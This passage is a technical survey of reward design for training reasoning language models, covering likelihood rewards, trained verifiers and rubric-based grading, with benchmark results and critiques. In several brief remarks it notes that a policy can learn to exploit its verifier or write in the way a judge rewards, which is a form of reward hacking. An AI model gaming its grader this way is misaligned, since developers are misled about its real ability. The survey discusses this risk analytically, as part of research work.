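The first part is the ordinary policy gradient for the chain. The second is supervised fine-tuning on the reference answer, weighted by how well the chain supports that answer. VeriFree subtracts the RLOO baseline only in the first part. The policy did not sample the reference answer, so the gradient in the second part doesn't average to zero, and a baseline there would bias the update. Leaving out the baseline altogether lowered final accuracy by more than 3%.

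### Origins in latent-variable training

The idea of training on reasoning that makes a known answer probable is older than VeriFree. Earlier researchers treated the chain of thought as a latent variable, an unobserved step between question and answer. They started from supervised learning and aimed to raise the log of the answer's average probability over all possible chains, $\log \mathbb{E}_z[\pi_\theta(a^* \mid p,z)]$. This is hard to optimise directly, but they could instead raise the average of the log-probabilities, which is a lower bound because the average of the logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average.

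LaTRO, a method from 2024, uses such a bound. As Zhou and colleagues present it, the reward for a chain is

$$\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid p,z) - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid p)}$$

The second term penalises chains that have become much more probable than they were under the reference policy, much as a KL penalty does. LaTRO also has a supervised term for the answer, but with a fixed weight of 1. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the fixed weight does harm, though they did not test this separately. If a chain concludes that 7 apples are left and the reference answer is 6, LaTRO still trains the policy to write 6, which could teach it to ignore its own reasoning. VeriFree gives that update almost no weight, because 6 is improbable after such a chain. Researchers also disagree about whether to use the logarithm. JEPO, a related method from 2025, also uses it, and Kwiatkowski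 and colleagues favour it.

### How VeriFree compares with a trained verifier

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models of three sizes on about 61,000 questions from WebInstruct, a collection of questions and answers from the web on many subjects. For comparison, they trained the same models with a verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that other researchers had fine-tuned to decide whether two answers are equivalent. They tested on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering subjects from law to physics, and SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines. Scores are the percentage of questions answered correctly.

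| Benchmark | Model | Before training | VeriFree | Trained verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-1.7B | 33.3 | 46.9 | 47.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 47.2 | 63.5 | 63.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-8B | 59.8 | 67.2 | 65.9 |
| SuperGPQA | Qwen3-1.7B | 17.4 | 24.8 | 24.5 |
| SuperGPQA | Qwen3-4B | 24.7 | 35.1 | 34.3 |
| SuperGPQA | Qwen3-8B | 31.0 | 38.0 | 37.1 |

VeriFree matches the trained verifier without keeping a second model in memory. The small leads for the larger models are weaker evidence because the verifier runs, unlike the VeriFree runs, also penalized missing answer boxes and answers whose length differed from the reference. Even so, the likelihood reward produced large gains in subjects where few people would try to write matching rules. It also helped on mathematics benchmarks when Zhou and colleagues removed all mathematics from the training data.

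They also report a correlation of 0.82 between MMLU-Pro accuracy and the average probability of the reference answer during training. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because training raises that probability directly, and any two quantities that rise during a run will correlate.

The method still depends on the choice of data. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions whose reference answers had fewer than seven tokens, and used a 72-billion-parameter model to remove poor questions. A wrong reference answer does as much harm as it would with an exact check. Testing a model still requires grading its answers, for which Zhou and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and the Math-Verify library.

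The identity with the binary reward also holds only when there is a single acceptable string and the verifier requires an exact match, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains in a survey of these methods. Suppose that after some chain the policy writes "0.5" with a probability of 0.7 and "1/2" with a probability of 0.2. It is right 90% of the time, but if the reference is "1/2", the reward is 0.2. Like a string comparison, a likelihood reward gives no credit for correct answers written differently from the reference, but the effect is to lower the chain's reward rather than set it to zero.

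The discount does less damage than an outright rejection. It is probably similar for other good chains for the same question, so their rewards are still higher than those of bad chains. The supervised term also gradually moves the policy towards the form of the reference answer. Zhou and colleagues checked this by adding other correct forms of each answer to a mathematics dataset, which improved results only slightly. But mathematical answers have fewer forms than answers written in sentences.

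### Turning several token probabilities into one reward

One improbable token can make a product of probabilities very small. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a three-token reference answer whose tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one chain, and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another. Only the first token's probability differs, by 0.04, perhaps because the policy would have begun with a synonym. The table shows how the two chains score under four ways of combining the probabilities.

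| Reward | Example of use | First chain | Second chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | VeriFree | 0.0063 | 0.0315 |
| Geometric mean (cube root of the product) | basis of NOVER | 0.185 | 0.316 |
| Arithmetic mean | RLPR | 0.537 | 0.550 |
| Logarithm of the product | GeneralThinker | −5.07 | −3.46 |

The product scores the second chain five times as high as the first, while the arithmetic mean scores them nearly equally. Taking the logarithm turns the factor of five into a difference of 1.61, however small the products are. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses the logarithm to give different rewards to responses that a binary verifier would score the same.

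For a single question, the product, the geometric mean and the logarithm rank chains in the same order, because the reference answer and its length are fixed. They differ only in the size of the gaps between scores. The arithmetic mean can change the order, because high probabilities on several easy tokens can offset a low probability on a hard one.

Yu and colleagues chose the arithmetic mean, which mattered a great deal in their experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 non-mathematical questions from the same WebInstruct source, without limiting the length of the answers. The model scored 55.4% on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems to science problems, and 56.5% on Minerva, a set of quantitative problems. When they replaced the mean with the likelihood of the whole answer, the scores were 33.5% and 34.2%, below those of the untrained model. Their formula for this alternative takes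 the $n$th root, but their argument is about the plain product, so it isn't clear which one they ran. VeriFree limits answers to seven tokens to keep the products from becoming too small.

The arithmetic mean can overrate a bad chain of reasoning, because the policy is given the earlier tokens of the reference answer when it predicts the later ones. Suppose the reference is "not guilty" and a chain concludes that the defendant is guilty. The policy gives "not" a probability of 0.01, but gives "guilty" a probability of 0.99 after "not". The mean is 0.5, even though the chain would almost never lead to the right verdict. The mean is no longer the probability of being correct, and the identity that justified VeriFree doesn't apply to it.

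### NOVER and ranking

*NOVER* avoids the question of scale by rewarding ranks. It computes the perplexity of the reference answer after each chain (the inverse of the geometric mean of its token probabilities), corrects for the length of the chain, and sorts the responses to the same question by the result. For questions with one correct answer, only the response with the lowest perplexity earns a reward. For open-ended questions, every response earns a reward according to its rank. Responses with both lower perplexity and shorter reasoning than others in the group earn an extra reward, and responses in the wrong format earn nothing.

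These additions followed failed runs that used only the rank and format rewards. Some of those runs ended in long, garbled reasoning and others in almost none, such as a single word naming the subject of the question. NOVER reduced the problem by computing perplexity with a copy of the policy that it updates every 100 steps. The complete method ran for over 200,000 steps without either failure.

The NOVER experiments covered tasks that are hard to check exactly, including social reasoning, translation and story writing, with about 2,000 training examples for most tasks. Across seven test sets, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 31.1% before training, 38.9% after supervised fine-tuning on the same examples and 47.3% after NOVER. A language model graded the open-ended answers, so these figures depend partly on its judgment.

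Supervised fine-tuning outscored NOVER, 29.7% to 23.4%, on one further test, FANToM, where some questions have false premises and the model should decline to answer. The model rarely declined on its own, so NOVER had few such responses to reinforce. VeriFree's supervised term could in principle help here because it trains directly on the reference answer, but its weight is tiny if the policy assigns that answer a very low probability.

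In an unusual variant of NOVER, the desired output is the text that would normally be the chain of thought. The model writes a story and then an assessment of it, and the reference answer is a set of criteria for good stories. A story gets a higher reward if it makes those criteria more probable as the assessment, so the training data needs no example stories. The variant scored 64.4% on the story-writing test, compared with 50.8% for ordinary NOVER, and human readers preferred its stories on every criterion.

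### Subtracting what the policy knew without reasoning

Some reference answers are easy to guess, and a chain of thought deserves no credit for that. RLPR therefore scores the reference answer twice, once after the chain ($r$) and once directly after the question with no reasoning ($r'$). The reward is the improvement, limited to the range from 0 to 1:

$$\hat{r} = \mathrm{clip}(r - r',\, 0,\, 1)$$

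In the verdict example, suppose the policy gives "not" a probability of 0.5 without reasoning, so that $r' = 0.745$. A chain that raises this probability to 0.9 has a mean of 0.945 and gets a reward of 0.2. The chain that leads toward a guilty verdict gets no reward because its mean of 0.5 is below $r'$. Subtracting $r'$ removes the credit for the easy second token.

The score without reasoning is the same for every response to a question, so subtracting it does not by itself change the advantages in GRPO or RLOO, which already subtract the group's mean reward. *NOVER* omits this kind of step as redundant for that reason. With a group baseline, RLPR's subtraction can matter only through the lower limit, which gives every chain that made the answer less probable the same reward of 0.

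Yu and colleagues found that going back to the plain mean lowered scores by 2.7 points on TheoremQA (about 20 of the 747 problems in their version) and 2.4 points on Minerva. The limit may well help, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the arithmetic mean, which made a difference of over 20 points on both tests.

RLPR also filters prompts during training. DAPO discards prompts whose responses all earn the same reward, but probabilities almost never tie exactly, so RLPR discards prompts whose rewards have a low standard deviation. A fixed threshold would become too strict or too loose as training changes the spread of the rewards, so RLPR sets the threshold using a moving average of recent standard deviations. Without the filter, scores fell by 2.9 and 1.4 points.

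### Testing the reward against human judgments

Yu and colleagues also tested the reward apart from its effect on training. They sampled eight responses to each question, had people grade them, and kept 50 mathematical and 50 general questions that had both correct and incorrect responses. They measured how often each reward ranked a correct response above an incorrect one. This measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

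On mathematics, a rule-based verifier had an AUC of 0.95 and the trained 1.5-billion-parameter verifier had 0.92. On general questions, their AUCs were 0.61 and 0.69. If the rule-based verifier never accepted a wrong answer, an AUC of 0.61 would mean it accepted only about 22% of the correct ones. RLPR's reward beat the trained verifier by at least 2% on mathematics and 20% on general questions, where its AUC was therefore about 0.83 or higher. It beat the trained verifier even when a model with half a billion parameters supplied the probabilities.

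This is good evidence that the probability of a reference answer carries information about correctness that matching rules miss. But it comes from only 100 questions, and the responses didn't come from a policy trained on this reward, so it doesn't show how well the reward resists hacking.

The benefit is less clear where exact checks already work. Yu and colleagues added their reward to a rule-based one on mathematical data, arguing that 199 is a better answer than 1 when the reference is 200. Scores rose from 44.8% to 48.8% on TheoremQA but fell from 50.0% to 49.0% on Minerva. It is also debatable whether 199 deserves any credit if the question asks for an exact count.

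### Correct answers in different words

The main objection to likelihood rewards is that they favour the reference answer's wording as well as its meaning. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) gives the example of the question "Is quantum physics deterministic?", with the reference answer "No". A policy that tends to answer in full sentences may write "Quantum physics is not deterministic" and give the bare word "No" a low probability, so it receives a small reward even though its reasoning is sound.

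Their remedy, Conditional Expectation Reward (CER), scores the answer the policy actually wrote. It is the probability of the reference answer averaged over the chains of thought that could have led to the written answer. If two answers mean the same thing, the same chains should tend to support both. The program estimates this from $M$ sampled chains $z_1, \ldots, z_M$ for the question:

$$\rho(a, a^*) \approx \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \pi_\theta(a \mid p, z_j)\,\pi_\theta(a^* \mid p, z_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \pi_\theta(a \mid p, z_j)}$$

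Suppose three chains give "No" probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.02, and give the full sentence probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0. The full sentence's reward is $(0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.5)/0.5 = 0.56$. The answer "Yes" has probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, so it comes mostly from the third chain and its reward is only 0.07. CER can reuse the group of chains that training already samples for each question, but it has to score each distinct answer after each chain.

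Xiao and colleagues prove that CER has the same expected value as an exact-match reward, even though CER can reward paraphrases and exact matching does not. CER depends on the policy's parameters, so following its full gradient would push the policy towards the exact string. Xiao and colleagues instead treat the reward as a fixed number during each update, which drops the part of the gradient that comes from how the reward changes with the parameters. The updates then reinforce any answer with a high score, including paraphrases.

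The same mechanism gives partial credit to near misses. Asked how many positive multiples of 7 below 1,000 end in 3, a policy in training gave 14, 13 and 94 as answers. The correct answer, 14, earned 0.752 and 94 earned almost nothing, but 13 earned 0.313, over 40% of the reward for the correct answer. Xiao and colleagues think 13 was rewarded for being numerically close. The reward could equally reflect a reasoning chain that left the policy unsure whether it had counted one too few.

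They compared CER with other rewards on Qwen3 base models, training once on 50,000 general questions and once on 7,500 math questions. The scores are averages over six benchmarks, and the hours are the training time for the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Reward | General data, 4B | General data, 8B | Mathematics, 4B | Mathematics, 8B | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 46.5 | 49.5 | 40.5 | 44.7 | 45.2 |
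| Rule-based verifier | 47.6 | 51.7 | 47.7 | 51.1 | 54.7 |
| Trained verifier | 47.7 | 51.8 | 45.7 | 50.3 | 57.5 |
| VeriFree | 44.9 | 48.4 | 45.5 | 48.5 | 58.7 |
| CER | 48.7 | 52.3 | 47.6 | 50.8 | 67.4 |
| CER averaged with rules | 49.0 | 52.5 | 48.2 | 51.4 | – |

CER beats the rule-based verifier by about one point at 4 billion parameters on general data and is slightly behind it on mathematics. Averaging the two gives the best result in every column, which suggests they make different mistakes. CER is the slowest, but estimating it from two chains instead of 16 cut the time to 52.2 hours and still gave a score of 47.7.

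VeriFree does much worse here than in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. On general data it falls below exact matching, even though the two have the same objective when only one string counts as correct, so the difference must come from how the runs went in practice. Xiao and colleagues chose questions by subject and difficulty, not by answer length, and longer answers would disadvantage VeriFree's product. In their timings, VeriFree was also no faster than using a small trained verifier, though it still saves the memory for a second model.

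Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, take a different approach to the same objection. They keep RLPR's mean token probability, $r$, but compute it for the policy's own answer $a$ as well as for the reference. If the policy's answer is slightly less probable than the reference after the same chain, they assume that it says the same thing in other words and add a small bonus:

$$\bar{r} = \alpha\, r(a^*) + \beta\, \Delta r \cdot \mathbf{1}\!\left[\Delta r \le \frac{r(a^*)}{\gamma}\right], \qquad \Delta r = \max\big(r(a^*) - r(a),\, 0\big)$$

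The default settings are $\alpha = 0.99$, $\beta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 10$. The permitted gap widens as the policy assigns the reference answer a higher probability, so the bonus has little effect early in training.

With these settings the bonus is tiny. If the reference answer scores 0.8, the main term is 0.792 and the bonus is at most 0.0008. It could still matter when the chains in a group are almost tied, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences.

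On seven benchmarks of logic puzzles, programming and writing, Qwen2.5-7B reportedly averaged 46.5% with DARL and 37.0% with RLPR. The bonus does not account for most of this gain. When Huang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0, which should leave plain RLPR, their model scored 42.4% on an English logic test where their main comparison lists RLPR at 31.9%. Adding the bonus raised the score only to 43.9%. On a programming test, 8.6 of the 14.1 points gained over RLPR appeared without the bonus. But on writing, nearly all of the 3.4-point gain appeared only with the bonus, and writing is where varied wording should matter most.

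They also found that VeriFree scored 43.6% on these benchmarks, well ahead of RLPR, although RLPR had scored higher in Yu and colleagues' own comparison. The ranking of likelihood rewards evidently depends on the test and on who runs it.

### Taking the reward from ordinary text

Any document can supply reference answers without a dataset of questions, because the text that follows each passage can serve as the reference. He and colleagues classify methods that use this approach as rewards from unlabelled text. They distinguish these from rewards based on the model's own confidence, because the text supplies a correct answer that doesn't depend on the model.

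In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) reward a policy for predicting single tokens. The policy reads the beginning of a text, writes a chain of thought about what might come next, and then predicts the next token. It earns 1 if the prediction matches the text and 0 otherwise. A prediction of several tokens also earns 1 if it matches the text exactly and ends where a token ends. This is still an exact-match check, but the same check works for any document.

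Many tokens are easy to predict without reasoning, so generating a chain of thought for every token would be wasteful. Dong and colleagues therefore used a small model to find positions where the next token was uncertain and trained only on those. Their text was 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions, which is much more specialised than the web text they hope to use.

Training started from a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason. On the easiest of three groups of test tokens, this model's accuracy was 41.6% when it predicted directly and only 3.3% when it reasoned first. After training, it reached 45.1% with reasoning. On the hardest group, accuracy rose from 20.4% with direct prediction before training to 23.8% with reasoning after it. These gains are modest, given that the model has to generate a whole chain of thought for each token.

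More usefully, the training carried over to question answering, raising accuracy from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro and from 36.1% to 39.0% on SuperGPQA. The trained model stayed ahead of the original after both received the same further reinforcement learning with an ordinary verifier, scoring 58.3% against 52.7%.

Exact matching is especially harsh on ordinary text, where a sentence can often continue in many sensible ways. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use a likelihood reward instead. After a chain of thought $c$, the reward is the increase in the log-probability of the next token $x_t$, given the preceding text $x_{<t}$:

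$$r(c) = \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar{\pi}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $\bar{\pi}$ is a slowly updated copy of the policy, and it predicts the token without reasoning. If the copy gives the token a probability of 0.2 and the policy gives it 0.4 after its chain, the reward is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. A chain that makes the token less likely gets a negative reward. Averaged over possible next tokens, the reward measures how much the reasoning improves prediction, which Hatamizadeh and colleagues call information gain. Unlike the exact check, this reward gives a useful signal at every position, so nobody has to select uncertain tokens first.

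In their published algorithm, the slowly updated copy has no effect on the update, although they present it as a protection against reward hacking. The copy's score is the same for every chain at a given position, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward without a lower limit like RLPR's, so the score cancels exactly. This leaves only a comparison of the log-probabilities that different chains give the true next token.

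Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3-1.7B-Base using a billion tokens of general text, with one randomly chosen position per document. The model's average score on mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 30.3% to 36.0%, compared with 30.9% after ordinary next-token training on the same text. Generating chains of thought takes far more computation than ordinary training, but they report that the advantage remained when they gave the ordinary method 35 times as much data to equalise the computation.

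They then gave all the models the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with a verifier. The lead over ordinary training shrank from 5.2 points to 2.6, although they describe the gains as compounding. The lead also shrank for a 12-billion-parameter model, Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, from 22.8 points before this later training to 5.6 after it, averaged over science benchmarks. Much of the early advantage therefore seems to be ability that the usual later stages would have added anyway.

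## Using another model as the grader: trained verifiers and rubrics

A language model can recognise that "No" and "Quantum physics is not deterministic" are equally correct answers to the same question. Matching rules usually reject such a paraphrase, and most likelihood rewards give it too little credit, so many researchers use a second model to grade the policy's answers. With a reference answer, the grader only has to decide whether the two answers agree. Giving it a list of criteria lets it also score work with no single right answer, such as advice to a patient.

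Researchers first used such graders to choose among finished answers. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) describes fine-tuning a model to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution is correct, without giving it a reference answer. The score is the probability of "Yes". A 9-billion-parameter grader that reasoned before its verdict raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4% by choosing among another model's solutions. Using a grader's score as a training reward is harder, because the grader has to judge every response quickly and the policy adapts to the grader's mistakes.

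### A small verifier that learns from a larger model

In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) wanted to train on questions from many subjects. Google's Gemini 2.0 could have compared the answers, but they considered a model of that size too expensive to run throughout training, so they used Gemini's judgments to train a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters.

They began with the roughly 5 million entries in WebInstruct, traced them back to the original web pages, and kept only questions with a clear human-written answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro then picked out about a million with short, checkable answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote eight solutions to each question, and the team discarded questions where all eight were wrong or all eight were right. The all-wrong group contained many garbled or unsolvable questions, but discarding it also removed sound questions that were too hard for Gemini.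 About 230,000 questions remained, in subjects from physics to finance.

The verifier was trained on Gemini's solutions and Gemini's judgments of whether they matched the reference answers. It takes the question, the reference answer and the policy's short answer, writes a brief chain of thought, and ends with "true" or "false". For a question about the work needed to push a box across a rough floor, the reference answer is 4.9 J and the policy's is 4.9 N·m. These are equal, because a joule is a newton-metre. The trained verifier accepts the policy's answer, but Math-Verify rejects it.

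Of 50,000 answers that Gemini had judged correct, the rules accepted 22.2% and the trained verifier accepted 78.7%. This test measures only false negatives, so a verifier that accepted every answer would have scored 100%. It also assumes Gemini's judgments are correct, which favours a verifier that learned from Gemini.

The effect on the policy was much smaller. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 120 steps with each verifier and tested it on benchmarks including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They got the following scores, in percent.

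| Benchmark | Rule-based verifier | Trained verifier |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 58.1 | 60.1 |
| GPQA | 37.9 | 39.4 |
| SuperGPQA | 30.1 | 30.5 |
| Mathematics (average) | 50.0 | 50.4 |

The trained verifier recognised three and a half times as many correct answers as the rules did, but the policy gained at most two points from it. Perhaps the rules still rewarded enough correct answers for the policy to learn from. On MMLU-Pro, the rule-based run levelled off after about 60 steps while the verifier-based run kept improving, so a longer run might have widened the gap.

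The choice of questions may matter more than the choice of verifier. Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.2% on SuperGPQA after training on questions from all subjects and 29.8% after training on mathematics alone. This 4.4-point difference is larger than any in the table, although it comes from a different model and a longer run. Training on all subjects also raised this model's score on MMLU-Pro from 47.7% to 58.9%, and on TheoremQA from 29.1% to 45.3%.

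The reward still depends somewhat on wording. A response with no recognisable final answer gets −0.5, and an accepted answer gets

$$r = 1 - 0.05 \times \min\big(10,\; |\ell_{\text{ref}} - \ell_{\text{ans}}|\big)$$

where $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ and $\ell_{\text{ans}}$ are the lengths of the reference answer and the policy's answer. A correct answer in a full sentence can therefore earn half as much as a terse one.

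The whole training run took about two days for the 7-billion-parameter model and four for a 14-billion-parameter one on 32 H100 graphics processors. The verifier probably accounts for little of that time, since in Xiao and colleagues' timings, training with a trained verifier took about 5% longer than with a rule-based one. Zhou and colleagues object less to the running time than to the need for a strong verifier, the memory it takes up throughout training and the risk that the policy learns to exploit it.

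### Graded scores for longer answers

Su and colleagues built a larger verifier, with 7 billion parameters, for answers that are often longer than a number or a phrase. By their count, only 60.3% of the mathematics problems in their exam data and 45.4% of the questions from other subjects have a single numerical answer that rules can check.

Su and colleagues used 773,000 school mathematics problems, whose reference answers average between 34 and 54 words depending on school level, and 638,000 college exam questions from at least 48 subjects. The college questions were originally multiple choice, but they deleted the wrong options and kept the right one as a reference answer. This is the reverse of Nemotron-CrossThink's conversion and removes the reward for guessing.

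The verifier's training data came from a reinforcement learning run on a 7-billion-parameter policy, with 40,000 questions and four responses to each. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged every response against the reference answer, so no hand labeling was needed. A second 7-billion-parameter model then learned to reproduce these 160,000 judgments. Collecting responses during training gave the verifier examples of the uneven, badly formatted answers it would later have to grade.

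This training made the small model about as useful a grader as the large one. A policy reached 62.7% on the mathematics test with the 72-billion-parameter model as grader, 58.8% with an untrained 7-billion-parameter grader, and 62.5% with the trained one.

Su and colleagues also tried replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a graded score, the probability that the verifier assigns to the verdict "correct":

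$$r = \pi_\phi(\text{correct} \mid p, a^*, a)$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the verifier's parameters, and $a$ is the last line of the policy's response. This reward, unlike a likelihood reward, is a separate model's confidence that the policy's answer is right.

Suppose the verifier gives four answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.45 and 0.05 of being correct. Rounding these to pass/fail rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 gives RLOO advantages of 0.67, 0.67, −0.67 and −0.67. Using the probabilities themselves as rewards gives advantages of 0.53, 0.13, −0.07 and −0.60, so the two uncertain answers have little effect on the policy.

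The table gives the percentage accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on the college questions after training with each of three algorithms. REINFORCE is the basic policy gradient method, and REINFORCE++ is a later variant. Before training, the model scored 15.0%, and supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers raised that to 23.1%.

| Algorithm | Rules | 7B verifier, yes or no | 7B verifier, graded | 72B model, yes or no | 72B model, graded |
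|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 24.2 | 27.3 | 31.2 | 26.6 | 30.3 |
| RLOO | 26.3 | 28.1 | 30.0 | 28.4 | 30.6 |
| REINFORCE++ | 25.0 | 29.1 | 29.0 | 30.3 | 28.8 |

Graded scores improved results by two to four points with REINFORCE and RLOO. With REINFORCE++, they made no difference with the small verifier and slightly hurt results with the large one. On mathematics, graded and binary scores gave results within a point of each other under every algorithm, probably because most of the verifier's probabilities were already close to 0 or 1.

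The verifier's advantage grew with more data. As Su and colleagues increased the training set from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, accuracy on the college questions rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the verifier and fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with the rule-based reward, almost back to the untrained policy's level. But their rule accepted a response only if it contained the reference answer word for word, which is far stricter than the staged comparison in a good mathematics verifier. The result is therefore strong evidence against string matching on free-form answers, but weaker evidence about carefully written rules.

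The 72-billion-parameter model also graded the tests, which could favour a verifier trained on its judgments. The bias is probably small, because that model's verdicts closely matched GPT-4o's, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.86 on both test sets (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The verifier also worked on data from other sources. On a collection called NaturalReasoning, the result was 39.8% with the verifier and 29.4% with the rules.

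### Scoring a response against a rubric

Verifiers of this kind need a reference answer that settles whether a response is right. Much professional advice can be good in some ways and bad in others, so a rubric gives the judge separate criteria for those qualities.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from medicine. A 65-kilogram man has severe metabolic acidosis (dangerously acidic blood), and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The reference answer gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq) as the amount for a full correction, but only about 150 mEq as the initial dose, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm.

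The table shows four of the seven criteria in the rubric, with the weight Gunjal and colleagues assign to each category. Suppose response A calculates 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it, while response B recommends 150 mEq and explains why, without showing the calculation.

| Criterion | Category | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | Essential | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
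| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Notes that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |

If $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the judge finds that the response meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

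The weights add up to 3.0, so A scores 1.3/3.0 ≈ 0.43 and B scores 1.7/3.0 ≈ 0.57. Dividing by the total weight keeps scores comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. A rubric with a single criterion gives a binary reward.

If the group also contains one response that meets all four criteria and one that meets none, the GRPO advantages are 1.40 for the response that meets all four, 0.19 for B, −0.19 for A and −1.40 for the response that meets none. A check that passed only responses that met all four criteria would have given the other three the same reward.

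The example also shows a weakness of adding up points. Response A recommends about five times the reference dose, yet it earns three-quarters of B's reward. Under the instructions for writing rubrics, a response that misses an essential criterion is invalid, but in the weighted sum, missing one only lowers the reward.

Gunjal and colleagues therefore tested another method, in which the judge gets the whole rubric at once and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10, which the program rescales to between 0 and 1. The judge can then treat a wrong dose as disqualifying. With 16 responses per prompt and an average of 7.5 criteria, overall rating takes 16 judgments per prompt, compared with 120 for separate scoring. Overall rating also gave better results in their experiments, but separate scoring lets a developer see which criteria a response failed.

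### Who writes the rubrics, and how much they help

Writing rubrics by hand for tens of thousands of prompts would be slow, so Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write them for about 20,000 medical prompts and o3-mini for about as many science prompts. The model gets the question and its reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria, each of which must be specific enough for a non-expert to check without looking anything up. Besides the three categories above, the rubrics include "pitfalls", which cover common mistakes.

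The reference answer sometimes gives the model little to base a rubric on. One science prompt asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and the reference answer is a single sentence naming ethanol. Only one of the rubric's seven criteria can come directly from that sentence, so the model must have supplied most of the rest from the question and its own knowledge. The question also mentions "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of emulsifiers, and the rubric awards points for explaining how "immulcifiers" work.

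In the main experiments, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps on eight H100 GPUs, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They compared rubrics with a baseline in which the judge rated each response from 1 to 10 without criteria or a reference answer. They tested the medical policy on HealthBench, which has 5,000 medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and the science policy on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test. When the judge used a rubric to give one overall rating, results improved over the baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. Both figures are relative, so a 7% gain on a score of 35% would be about 2.5 percentage points.

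Rubrics written for each prompt did better than a fixed list of four general criteria, such as being correct and concise. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling the judge what a good answer to the particular question contains. A reference answer also provides some of this information, and in the main experiments the prompt-specific rubrics had only a small advantage over a judge that rated responses against the reference.

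A further experiment separates the two. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Reward or training method | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Plain rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9 |
| Rating against the reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, without the reference answer | 32.0 |
| Model-written rubric, with the reference answer | 35.9 |
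| Physician-written rubric | 34.8 |

Compared with a plain rating, giving the judge either a reference answer or a rubric raised the score by about eight points, and giving it a rubric based on the reference answer raised the score by 12. Writing the rubric without the reference answer lowered the score by 3.9 points. Using a stronger model to write the rubrics could recover some of this loss, since GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2% without reference answers, close to the result with the physicians' rubrics.

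Small differences in these scores may be noise, since another run with all the criteria, apparently under the same conditions as the 35.9% run, scored 37.2%. Removing the pitfalls left that score unchanged, and removing the category labels that mark importance raised it to 38.8%. These experiments give no evidence that weighting the criteria helps. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so having a broad set of criteria may matter more than weighting them.

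HealthBench favours this method because it also scores responses against rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. A policy could raise its score by learning to write in the way this judge rewards. GPQA-Diamond is a better test of whether the policy's reasoning improved, and the gain there was much smaller.

Rubrics also make smaller judges more useful. When Qwen-7B-Instruct was the judge, the trained policy scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% with plain ratings. With two larger Qwen judges the difference was under one point, and with GPT-4o-mini it was 2.6. A rubric lets a small judge check whether a response mentions 150 mEq of bicarbonate, even if the judge couldn't supply the right dose itself.

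Developers can combine rubrics with exact checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes work that used exact checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. The combination did better than either reward alone. The survey also describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise unsound steps, which a check on the final answer does not detect.

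### Graders that write their own criteria

Gunjal and colleagues fix the criteria before training begins. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter grader that writes criteria after reading the question and the responses. It then critiques each response and scores it from 1 to 10. Nobody has to prepare a rubric, and the criteria can address mistakes that a rubric written in advance would miss.

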